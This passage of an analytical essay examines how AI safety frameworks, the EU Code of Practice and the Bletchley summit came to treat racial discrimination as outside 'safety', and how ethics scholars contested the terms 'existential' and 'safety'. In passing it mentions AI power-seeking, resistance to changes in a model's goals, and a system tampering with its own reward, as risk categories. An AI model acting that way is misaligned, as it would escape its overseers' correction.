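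Several papers show that some safety methods, namely filters for toxic language and in one case alignment training, work badly for speakers of African American English. A filter may, for instance, mark an ordinary sentence in that dialect as abusive. When a medicine harms one group of patients more than others, doctors treat this as a question of drug safety, but the researchers who studied the filters wrote about them in terms of ethics. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described the racial harm in safety terms.

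### How much the definitions decide

Some of these results follow from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. If a team tests a chatbot for racist answers and presents the work at a language conference, the sorting rules put that paper under ethics unless the team treated the subject mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. This helps explain why few safety papers mention race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their rules partly determine where race research appears, and they offer three checks that they say do not depend on the labels.

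One check is how often safety papers discuss race, but the result depends on how the papers were labeled. The sorting rule has already removed from the safety class many of the papers most likely to mention race, so the count of eight isn't evidence that the rule made no difference.

The check on vocabulary is better. A model recorded whether each abstract described its harm in the language of safety, ethics, both or neither, regardless of the paper's class. However, the prompt also gave the model the paper's class and repeated the definitions, so the class could have influenced its answer. A second model gave the same answer for 96% of the papers that both models considered to be about race. After correction for chance, agreement was only moderate (0.46, where 1 is perfect), because almost every paper got the same answer and the models would have agreed on most of them by chance.

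The place of publication is the strongest check, since conference programmes are on record. Three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of those focused on race. Papers on any specialist subject cluster at specialist conferences, so a fairer comparison is with ethics papers as a whole, about 34% of which appeared at those three. Research on race is therefore more concentrated there than ethics research in general, although language-processing conferences published another third of it.

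The 11.3% figure for harm to people needs similar caution, because the coding rules did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people or social groups. An abstract about preventing AI from causing human extinction could therefore be coded as mentioning no harm to people. The figure still shows that few safety papers discuss identifiable victims, which was what Silva and Oduro wanted to know, but it isn't evidence of indifference to people in the other 89%.

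They also read only titles and abstracts, so a paper that reports error rates by race in its appendix would be classified as not addressing the subject. They left out journals, workshops, preprints, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, a natural place to publish a test for bias. One of them reviewed the 131 labels on which the two models disagreed and agreed with the study's label 73% of the time. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any errors the models shared were not corrected.

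Even with these limits, it seems safe to say that safety researchers rarely present race as part of their subject. The study's data mostly can't show why.

### Whether discrimination is severe enough

The simplest explanation is that discrimination, however wrong, is far less severe than extinction. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made this argument in a 2023 interview. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that all the other issues cease to matter once everybody is extinct, as Silva and Oduro record.

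The lists of severe risks cover much more than extinction. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals for a month could meet it while leaving more than 99.9% of humanity alive. Discrimination would not end the species, which would be a good reason to leave it off a list containing only extinction. But once existential-risk advocates and companies had widened the domain to include events like the cyberattack, they could no longer exclude discrimination for that reason alone.

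Whether discrimination can reach the lower bar depends on how one measures it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hiring model sorts 20 million applications a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them because of race. It would harm 200,000 people, but if each lost $5,000, the total would be $1 billion, a small fraction of the financial threshold. In medicine, discrimination could more realistically reach the bar by causing deaths. In a 2019 study of a health-care algorithm, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing its bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Some of the patients the algorithm passed over presumably became sicker as a result, though the study did not estimate how many died.

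Scale can also be the wrong measure for a right that exists to protect minorities. Commenting on the first draft of the EU Code, CDT (2024) objected to the words "large-scale" because companies might give small minorities low priority. A model that failed all 50,000 speakers of a minority language would harm half as many people as one that failed 1% of 10 million users, but it would shut out the whole group. CDT also argued that scale was hardly in doubt, since the AI Act regulates these models partly because so many people will use them.

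Severity probably helps explain why companies left discrimination out of their first frameworks, but it can't explain the change in Europe. The drafters had already limited the category to large-scale discrimination and still considered it a systemic risk. Discrimination did not become less severe in the two months between the close of comments on the second draft and the publication of the third.

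### Whether someone else already deals with it

The British organisers, by contrast, said they left bias out of the summit's main focus because others were already working on it. They mentioned the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Hiroshima AI Process and Britain's own plans for regulating AI. In Gusfield's terms, they disowned the problem by assigning it to somebody else.

Disowning a problem can be sensible, and need not mean neglecting it, when another institution already handles it. Most rich countries have long had laws against discrimination and courts that apply them, whereas no court has dealt with a system that escapes human control. The organisers also limited the event to around 100 participants, and an international meeting makes most sense for dangers that no country can handle alone.

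Not all existential-risk advocates thought that discrimination mattered less. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, a commentator at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk welcomed the references to fairness and bias. The commentator pointed out that these problems affect a huge range of systems already in use, including many that affect vulnerable communities, and warned that attention to frontier AI must not detract from work on them. This supports treating bias as a problem that extends beyond frontier AI, but it does not support the view that frontier AI is free of bias.

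The organisers' reason applies equally well to dangers that they kept. Terrorism and hacking are already crimes, and governments have police forces and intelligence agencies to deal with them. The organisers could reply that AI might overwhelm those agencies, but then they would have to ask whether it could overwhelm an equality commission too. They gave the same reason for setting aside misinformation, yet the declaration's paragraph on frontier AI still included it.

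Matt Clifford, one of the British prime minister's two representatives for the summit, told a House of Commons committee that he and his colleagues saw bias and discrimination as "dimensions of safety", and that AI might amplify old risks until they became different in kind. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had urged the government to define safety broadly enough to include discrimination in sifting job applications. Clifford seems to have accepted much the same definition, but it didn't determine the summit's focus. In a statement to Parliament afterwards, a minister described misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing" and dealt with inequality separately, among wider societal issues.

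The EU had a better-developed division of labour. Its AI Act sets rules for systems used in hiring, credit and policing, while the Code's chapter on systemic risk applies only to the general-purpose models underneath. An employer who uses a biased hiring system therefore already has legal obligations, but may not be able to correct a fault that the developer trained into the model. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) argues that risks to fundamental rights are specifically linked to how developers pre-train, set up and fine-tune their models. If so, leaving discrimination to the rules on hiring systems makes employers responsible for part of a problem that they can't solve.

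This explanation depends on what the other institutions then do. The organisers divided the work sensibly if regulators investigate biased AI systems, rejected applicants can find out that a model assessed them, and courts know how to treat the model's decisions. If few cases are ever brought, the organisers assigned the problem to an owner who had not accepted it. In its comments on the first draft, CDT doubted that anti-discrimination law was ready, because nobody yet knew how the law applied to this technology.

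### Why bias does not fit capability thresholds

Frontier safety frameworks mostly test what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a nerve agent. Bias doesn't fit this scheme well because it is a tendency rather than an ability, and a crude model can have it as easily as an advanced one. The EU Code makes the same distinction, listing "discriminatory bias" among models' propensities and bioweapons skills among their capabilities.

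This best explains what happened in Europe. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The second draft of the Code treated that phrase as one of several considerations for choosing risks, and it kept discrimination on the list. The final Code treats it as an essential characteristic and no longer includes discrimination as a specified risk. The law had not changed, so the drafters must have applied it more strictly. In their statement on the final version, the chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, because the definition centres on risks specific to the most advanced models.

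The explanation also correctly predicts how other risks were treated. Privacy violations don't require an advanced model either, and both CDT and CAIDP complained that the third draft had made assessing them optional. Manipulation, which can plausibly become more dangerous as models become more persuasive, stayed on the list.

However, a risk can involve a model's tendencies and still qualify. The Code's description of loss of control includes power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals, which are both tendencies. They become dangerous mainly in a capable system, so the drafters could still treat loss of control as specific to advanced models. The question is whether discriminatory tendencies also become dangerous mainly in capable systems.

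There is some evidence that discrimination changes as models become more advanced. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models judged people more harshly when they wrote in African American English. The larger models they tested showed less open prejudice against Black people but more of this covert kind. An advanced model may also be used by many more employers, landlords and hospitals than a crude one, so the same fault would affect all of them at once. Neither point proves that discrimination is specific to advanced models.

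A threshold for discrimination is not hard to imagine either. American employment regulators have used one since 1978. Under their "four-fifths rule", a hiring test deserves scrutiny if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If a test passes half the white applicants and 35% of the Black applicants, the ratio is 70% and the employer may have to justify the test. A framework could apply a similar rule to a model. A general-purpose model has no single pass rate, so a developer would have to choose which uses to test, but developers also have to choose which tasks to include in a test for bioweapons.

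Bias is therefore a poor fit for capability thresholds, but someone had to decide that only those thresholds would count. In Europe, according to the joint letter from CDT and its allies, some people had defended the third draft by saying it would make compliance easy because it followed frameworks that many companies already used. CDT and its allies reply that many of those frameworks, including Meta's and Google's, omit bias and discrimination. If following the companies' practice was an important reason, then the companies partly owned the European definition of systemic risk before officials had finished writing it.

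### American politics in 2025

Silva and Oduro write that research and policy even associated with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), the usual American name for programmes that support disadvantaged groups, are under attack. They worry that this makes it tempting to abandon work on racial harm. A company that wanted the goodwill of officials hostile to such work would have had reason to talk about cyberattacks instead of bias.

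The change in American politics in 2025 came too late to explain how the gap began. The British organisers gave most of the summit to other risks in the autumn of 2023. OpenAI published its first framework that December, with no category for discrimination, and Google DeepMind did the same the following May. The political change could have strengthened these decisions or made them harder to reverse.

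The political explanation fits the timing of the European change better, because the third draft appeared in March 2025. But the drafters had a legal reason for the change, and the downgrade also covered privacy, which has little to do with American arguments about diversity. The submissions on the second draft and the records of the drafters' meetings could help settle the matter. The political explanation would gain a lot of support if American companies or officials asked for the removal of discrimination in particular, but would lose most of its support if they asked for a shorter list of any kind.

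Academic ethics research on race has not declined so far. The number of papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and they made up about the same share of ethics research every year. This doesn't rule out a later decline, because researchers would have begun many of the 2025 papers before that year.

### Whether the line depends on whose harm it is

Silva and Oduro conclude that the distinction between catastrophe and bias depends on "whose harm is at stake", not on how severe the harm is. In their view, the listed catastrophes are those that would affect the people whom Western thought treats as representing all of humanity.

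They can't establish from their data that the identity of the victims matters, because they never measured severity. They would need to compare harms of similar size that fall on different people. Their figures show that racial harm is rarely treated as a safety problem, which we would expect if identity mattered, but also if safety researchers cared only about very large disasters or about what they can measure inside a model.

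Some of the evidence counts against their conclusion. The British organisers left mass automation and misinformation to others, as well as bias, although a wave of job losses could ruin many white professionals. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which could affect any voter. Only 28 of the safety papers dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons, even though those dangers would certainly affect the wealthy. Silva and Oduro call this surprising. It suggests that safety researchers mostly choose problems they can study with a model and a benchmark, which would lead them to neglect human victims of every kind.

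A weaker version of the claim is more convincing. A rule can disadvantage a group without mentioning it, which lawyers call indirect discrimination, and a severity threshold in dollars may have this effect. The same disaster destroys more expensive property in a rich neighbourhood than in a poor one, so its damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars sooner. Thresholds that count sudden events also favour people who are harmed all at once over people who lose jobs, loans and medical care one decision at a time. Such rules can lead to less attention to harm to Black people even if nobody values Black lives less. On this version, the explanation based on severity and the one based on who is harmed could both be true.

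An experiment could help separate the explanations. Researchers could ask the people who write frameworks to rate imaginary risks that differ in only one respect. In one case, a medical model gives bad advice and 5,000 patients from every part of the population die. In another, the same number die, but most of them are Black. If the writers rated the second case as less important, the victims' identity would matter in itself. Researchers could also vary whether the deaths are spread over ten years, whether an existing law covers them, and whether a much weaker model would have made the same mistake. People may answer more carefully in an experiment than they do at work, so the results would be worth comparing with the drafts and comments that led to real frameworks, especially NVIDIA's and Cohere's, where somebody must have argued for keeping discrimination in.

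## Attempts to extend "existential" and "safety" to present harms

From 2023, some AI ethics scholars and their allies tried to widen the meanings of "existential" and "safety", words that existential-risk advocates had made familiar. This was domain expansion too, this time by the ethics side of the dispute. These scholars and their allies argued that a risk can be "existential" for a single person, that present harms could accumulate until civilisation collapses, and that "AI safety" should mean protection from every harm AI causes. Only the argument about collapse keeps the established meaning of "existential risk", and each of the three arguments needs different evidence.

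### Existential for whom

Meredith Whittaker responded within days to Hinton's remark that Gebru's worries were not "existentially serious". In a Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, which Upcarta's listing (2023) dates to 5 May, she called it "stunning" that anyone would deny that such harms are existential, when they fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers. She said she heard the remark as "Those aren't existential to me", and continued in Hinton's voice, as a rich man with investments in AI start-ups who would be in danger only if a "sci-fi fantasy" came true.

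Whittaker's "to me" makes "existential" describe a danger to the person who faces it, whereas Bostrom and his successors use the word for a danger to humanity as a whole. Ordinary English allows her use, since a new bypass can be an existential threat to a village shop. The rest of her answer is a guess at Hinton's motives, which have no bearing on whether he was right.

Whittaker, by then president of the Signal Foundation, also said that nothing suggested large models had a "spark of consciousness", and that people could still unplug the servers. The first point doesn't rebut the argument that AI could cause extinction, because that argument doesn't require a conscious system. The second is a better objection, though it assumes that people would notice the danger in time and agree to act.

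Women, and Black women in particular, had raised concerns about AI years earlier, and part of her complaint was that the public had found them easy to ignore until "the father" spoke. Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team with Gebru, told Fortune (2023) the same week that it was "a privilege" for Hinton to jump past the discrimination already happening. Both women disputed Hinton's ownership of the problem as much as his definition of it.

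Joy Buolamwini's use of "existential" is more literal. She calls people harmed by AI systems "excoded". When Strickland asked her about superintelligence in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini replied that the "x-risk" she worried about was the risk of being excoded. Her examples included weapons that choose for themselves whom to kill, and systems that kill people "slowly" by keeping them from health care, housing and work. In October 2023 she had pointed out that a self-driving car that fails to detect pedestrians can kill someone without being superintelligent. She describes the slower deaths as structural violence, a term the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung introduced in 1969 for the harm institutions do by denying people what they need.

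Some of the people Buolamwini has in mind die, so her use of "existential" is closer to the literal meaning than Whittaker's. But others soon applied the word to bias in general. The title of the Center for Humane Technology's *Why AI Bias Is Existential with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* makes a much stronger claim than its summary, which says that bias poses risks to marginalised people.

### Harris in London

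Vice President Harris was the most powerful speaker to make the argument, on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley Park summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she told an audience at the American embassy in London that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-formulated bioweapons are often called existential threats because they could end humanity. Both examples involve people misusing AI. She didn't mention a system escaping human control, the danger that had once been nearly the whole subject of existential risk from AI.

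Harris then said that other threats that were already causing harm "also feel existential" to many people. She described an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Her last example was the threat to democracy if people can no longer tell fact from fiction.

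Cases like the young father's have happened. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two daughters, after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to footage of a shoplifter, and held him for about 30 hours. That was a serious injustice, but "existential" describes the feeling of such an arrest more accurately than its effects, and Harris seems to have chosen the word "feel" with some care.

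The argument is weak because it relies on the urgency of the older meaning of "existential". People accept that existential threats demand action because everyone could die and nobody would be left to repair the damage. A threat that is existential for one person has neither feature. About 60 million people die every year, and whatever killed each of them was existential in this sense, so the word would also cover heart disease and accidental falls. Governments could no longer use it to decide which dangers to deal with first, which was its main use.

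A defender could say that Harris was objecting to that way of ranking dangers. For the man who dies after an insurer's software cuts off his treatment, the loss is total and irreversible, and the survival of eight billion others doesn't make it less so. This is a fair reason not to overlook harm to individuals because other dangers threaten far more people. But laws on health insurance and false imprisonment already rest on that reason without using the word "existential". The word mainly draws attention to the victims, which is probably why Harris used it.

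In her next sentence, Harris said that to define AI safety, governments must address the "full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions. The Independent quoted "full spectrum" in its headline, *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle 'full spectrum'*. Harris also announced an American AI Safety Institute and a national programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. Doctors had talked about patient safety for decades, so the hospital programme used "safety" in an established sense.

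Her own administration soon separated the two kinds of harm again. In March 2024 the White House budget office gave federal agencies rules for "safety-impacting" AI and "rights-impacting" AI, and discrimination fell mostly under the second heading. Agencies had to test and monitor both kinds. The Trump administration replaced the rules in April 2025 and merged the headings into "high-impact AI", which covers significant effects on rights or safety. Either set of rules could give some protection to a person whom a federal algorithm treated unfairly, whether or not anyone considered the harm existential or a matter of safety.

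### Harm that accumulates into collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, widens the list of causes of existential catastrophe but still defines it as either human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. She uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the view that the catastrophe would be abrupt and large, usually caused by a superintelligence. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that such a catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history".

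Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor. Her argument uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another.

1. Many separate AI systems cause local damage, such as lost jobs, stolen data or false news.
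2. The damage spreads along particular connections, for instance from the labour market into politics.
3. Different kinds of damage make one another worse. A government that increases surveillance provokes resistance, and then answers the resistance with more surveillance.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new shock is more likely to add to the trouble than to prompt a repair.
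5. A shock that a healthier society would have survived brings down several systems together.
6. Because the whole world depends on those systems, no part of it is in a condition to rebuild.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the steps with a story called MISTER, an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Hackers can break in through household devices, and few people trust any recording. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, old disinformation turns the blackouts into riots, hospitals and communication networks fail, and regional conflicts grow into wars while every government is busy with its own emergency.

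She answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than Rome was, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The disease and its economic effects did spread everywhere, so the example is good evidence for step 2. But it is poor evidence for step 6, because global connections also carry vaccines and emergency loans, and world output, which fell by about 3% in 2020, was above its earlier level the following year.

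The second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because recognising it would lead governments to monitor thresholds and early signs of instability. She suggests a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Much of that financial monitoring began after the 2008 crisis, which earlier regulators largely failed to foresee despite having much better data than anyone has about AI. She gives a reason to try monitoring but doesn't show that it would work.

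Another difficulty is that the trigger in Kasirzadeh's story is too large for her hypothesis. She says that a modest disturbance could bring down a society that is already fragile enough, but her example is a simultaneous attack on the electricity supply of three continents. Brundage and colleagues might have listed that attack as a grave danger even to a healthy society. A story in which a failed harvest or a bank run ended civilisation would be harder to believe, but it would illustrate the hypothesis better.

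Discrimination also contributes very little to the collapse in the story, which comes from cyberattacks, markets, disinformation and war. It appears under rights infringement, as unfair profiling that deepens inequality, but the collapse would still happen if every hiring tool and police camera in 2040 were perfectly fair. Kasirzadeh acknowledges in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications. Her argument therefore extends existential risk to some of the ethics scholars' concerns, such as surveillance and job losses, but does little to include discrimination, the concern that official lists most often left out.

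It is unclear how likely any of this is. Kasirzadeh writes that there is "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, and proposes computer simulations to test it. The two could be equally plausible and both very unlikely. The early steps make the later ones more likely, so multiplying the probabilities of the six steps as if they were independent would give too low a figure. Governments can also measure some of the early steps now, which is harder to do with a superintelligence's goals.

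Existential-risk advocates can accept this expansion more easily than Harris's because it keeps their standard of severity. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already included social weakness in their formula for existential risk, and Critch and Krueger had listed social conditions that make disaster more likely. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues, several of whom work on existential risk, argued in "Gradual Disempowerment" that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI gradually replaces them, without a sudden takeover. Decisive and accumulating catastrophes differ more in their remedies than in their outcomes. Kasirzadeh wants central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, to guard against the first, and sector-by-sector monitoring to guard against the second.

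### Whether "safety" was ever narrow

In July 2023, *Science* published "AI safety on whose terms?", an editorial by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on its AI Bill of Rights. They wrote that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current products. They considered the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and called for a sociotechnical one, which would study a model together with the people and institutions around it. They also argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count. Like Harris, Lazar and Nelson wanted safety to cover more kinds of harm, but they also wanted more people involved in deciding what it covers.

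Whether either request amounts to domain expansion depends on what "AI safety" already covered. Kasirzadeh and the computer scientist Bálint Gyevnar reviewed the literature to find out. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, they argue that AI safety grew out of the same engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer, and that the field has only recently become identified with extinction. They warn that this association may put off researchers who have other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general.

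Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes of published research, Web of Science and Scopus, on 1 November 2023. A paper had to use a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search produced 2,666 papers, and following up the citations of 11 influential works added 117. They then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383 papers, about 14% of the total.

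They sorted these by the risk that each paper addressed. From most common to least common, the risks were:

- noisy or unusual data
- lack of monitoring, including systems whose workings nobody can inspect
- badly specified systems
- lack of control over what a system does
- unsafe exploration, when a system learns by trying things out
- deliberate attacks on a model
- conditions that change after training
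- undesirable behaviour, such as a system that tampers with its own reward

Most of the 383 papers offer practical work such as algorithms, simulations and tests. The few directly about extinction fall in the last and smallest group. On this evidence, the claim that AI safety has always been about extinction is wrong, at least for research in journals and conference proceedings.

The order of the list depends a good deal on the method. "Robust" is a very common word in machine learning, often meaning that a program still works when some of its data are wrong, so a search for it will find many papers on noisy data. Requiring a safety motive would remove only some of them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out internet forums and preprints, except for preprints they reached through citations. They acknowledge this limit, which most affects their coverage of work by existential-risk advocates.

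None of the eight risks is discrimination. Privacy appears under two of the headings, but the review's range is mostly across engineering topics. A study of one hospital's biased algorithm might have been excluded for covering too narrow a use, and the search had no term for bias or fairness, so the omission doesn't prove that safety researchers ignored the subject. Still, the review gives more support to a safety engineer who feels crowded out by talk of extinction than to an ethics scholar who wants bias to count as safety, which does look like an expansion of the definition.

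### What a wide definition would do

Harding and Kirk-Giannini focus more on what "AI safety" ought to mean than on what it has meant. They propose that research belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. They say many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but work with a narrower one in practice. As an example, they quote the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers whose stated main reason for existing is that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. They also reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because philosophers who study whether machines would seek power don't use engineering methods.

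They judge each definition by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether it helps to reduce harm. On the first test, they point out that interpretability, resistance to attack and training with human feedback all concern models that exist now and have no special connection to extinction. A field limited to future catastrophe would therefore exclude much of its best-known work. It would also separate problems that share a cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because of the text it learned from.

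Someone who prefers a narrow field can reply that purpose is what matters, since researchers practise on today's models only because the dangerous ones don't exist yet. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this reply depends on the extra premise that lessons from present models will carry over to future ones, and that only people already worried about catastrophe will bother to state it. Two teams could then run the same experiment but belong to different fields because of what they wrote in their introductions. That seems a real drawback, since each team could miss the other's results.

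For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community that follows each definition. A community that ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent will do better than one that considers only catastrophe, because it has every project to choose from. This is nearly true by definition, but it assumes that the wider community would rank by merit, whereas actual researchers also follow grants, fashion and whatever is easiest to publish. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that exist. If so, a wide field might drift towards present systems for convenience and neglect dangers for which there are no data. Protecting work on those dangers is a good reason to have a narrow field.

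They consider a version of this worry, that research on catastrophe would lose priority. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would keep its place if it deserved one, which they suspect it doesn't. A wider definition would therefore bring the disagreement inside the field without resolving it, because the ranking depends on probabilities that their paper does not try to settle. If the chance of human extinction from AI this century is 1%, the expected loss is about 80 million lives, and a project that removed a thousandth of that risk would save 80,000 in expectation. Few projects on present harms could match that, so ranking by merit would still put extinction first. If the chance is one in a billion, the same project would save less than one-hundredth of a life in expectation.

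A term that covers every harm can't set priorities by itself. This is a stronger objection to widening "existential", which was meant to mark severity, than to widening "safety". "Medicine" covers both colds and cancer, and hospitals still decide whom to treat first because they judge severity separately. Cardiologists also have their own journals, even though medicine is broad, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini probably go too far when they say that their argument counts against any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever people call it.

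Their practical proposals are more modest. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear in the same venues, AI companies to combine their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to support safety work that doesn't mention catastrophe. They also want officials who discuss AI safety to hear from experts on both kinds of harm. Officials could invite both groups without merging the fields, but a minister who calls a meeting on safety will plausibly ask for a list of safety experts first.

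Others have responded to the broader meaning of "safety" by replacing the word. Yudkowsky began calling his concern "AI notkilleveryoneism", an ugly name that few people would want to broaden. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new name made this domain contraction easier, because even if ethics scholars had won the argument over the meaning of "safety", the institute no longer used the word.

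### Refusing the words

Some critics of the extinction argument don't want to use its vocabulary. In the *Scientific American* article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Hanna (2023) list wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation and faked pornography, and say these are the real threat rather than the "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". They open by calling the harms real and routine, but not existential. They also put "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks. Gebru and Torres object to the ideas behind the vocabulary as well, because of where those ideas came from.

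The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and colleagues made a milder argument in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2024. They criticised "calamity thinking" in writing about AI ethics and recalled a Buddhist tale in which a hare mistakes a falling fruit for the end of the earth and sets off a stampede with its panic. They warned against considering extinction in isolation because this sidelines other ethical questions.

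The linguist George Lakoff made the tactical case for refusing a rival's words in *Don't Think of an Elephant!* (2004). He argued that people who use their opponents' language strengthen the opponents' frame, even when they use it to disagree. In Gusfield's terms, borrowing the word may concede ownership of the problem. A scholar who calls bias existential accepts that problems matter when they are existential, and then has to satisfy whoever decides which problems qualify. Hinton could dismiss Gebru's concerns in two words because he was judging them by his own test.

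The European Union's Code of Practice fits this worry, since covering discrimination stopped being compulsory there under a definition of systemic risk built around the most capable models. The AI Act's rules on hiring, credit and policing did not depend on that definition. This is only one case, though, and the Code did for a time bring discrimination into the discussion of the most advanced models, which the rules on hiring would not have done.

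Borrowing the language of safety can also limit what ethics scholars can say. Harding and Kirk-Giannini admit that even their wide definition of safety leaves out questions about power, legitimacy and justice for people AI has already harmed, because these are not mainly about reducing harm. Suppose a welfare office uses an algorithm that never makes a mistake but gives claimants no explanation and no appeal. A safety researcher may find nothing to fix, but many ethics scholars would still object that the office owes claimants reasons and a chance to respond. They would have to make that objection in terms other than safety.

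Refusal has a drawback when it involves calling extinction imaginary, as Bender and Hanna do. That is a prediction about technology, and it may need defending again each time models improve. Advocates for the man who lost his health plan don't need that prediction. The insurer wronged him whether or not superintelligence is possible, and they can say so without using the word "existential" or taking a position on extinction.

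## Does attention to extinction reduce attention to present harms?

Many critics of the extinction warnings also complain that the warnings take attention away from people already harmed by AI, who need it. This distraction argument is a prediction about how newspapers, ministries and foundations behave, so it can be tested against evidence, unlike a dispute over what "safety" should mean.

The argument that fears about AI's future distract from present harms predates ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* in 2016 that such fears were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Some interviewees in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) made a similar argument about stories of superintelligence. By 2024 a committee of the British House of Lords had made it too. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural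 imposition*, the committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks it listed were cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, so an official could focus on those without addressing other present harms, such as biased loan decisions.

### The argument in four premises

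The fullest version comes from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay of July 2023. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what to attend to, so attention tends to bunch. From this they conclude that making extinction a global priority must divert attention and resources from present problems. Their reasoning needs four premises:

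1. Attention, money and official time are limited.
2. Claims about extinction have taken a larger share of them.
3. That share came from present harms and not from something else.
4. Laws, research or enforcement on present harms are worse as a result.

Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction from AI to continue, but they object to ranking that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. They compare it to an asteroid strike, which would be terrible but is so unlikely that governments sensibly spend little on it.

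The word "distraction" implies that attention should have stayed on present harms. A fire alarm that empties a lecture hall draws the audience's attention away from the lecturer, but nobody would call it a distraction if the building was on fire. Similarly, someone who thinks extinction is likely could accept all four premises and conclude that the attention has gone where it should. "Displacement" is a better word for the factual question because it leaves open which danger is greater.

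### What limited attention implies

The premise that attention is limited has a long history in the study of social problems. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in "public arenas", such as newspapers, courts, legislatures, foundations and research communities. Each arena has a carrying capacity, the number of problems it can deal with at one time, which analysts can measure in airtime, staff or money. Individuals can also feel compassion for only a limited number of problems.

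On this model, how much attention a problem gets has little to do with how many people it harms. Arenas favour drama and novelty, and audiences tire of subjects they hear about too often. The end of humanity is more dramatic than a faulty credit score, so the model gives some reason to expect extinction to attract attention regardless of its probability.

But in this model, a gain for extinction need not be a loss for discrimination. Shaimaa and Bialous (2023), in *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States*, explain that problems compete at two levels. Framings of a subject compete to define it, and the subject competes with other subjects. Suppose a newspaper prints ten stories about AI in a month, eight on present harms and two on extinction. A year later it prints sixty in a month, thirty on each. Present harms have fallen from 80% of the AI coverage to 50%,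 but the number of stories about them has risen from eight to thirty. The fifty extra AI stories took space from something else, perhaps cryptocurrency.

A critic could answer that without the talk of extinction there would have been forty-five stories on present harms. That may be right, and counting the printed stories can't refute it. The distraction argument depends on what would have happened without that talk, but most of the evidence on both sides only shows what happened before and after it.

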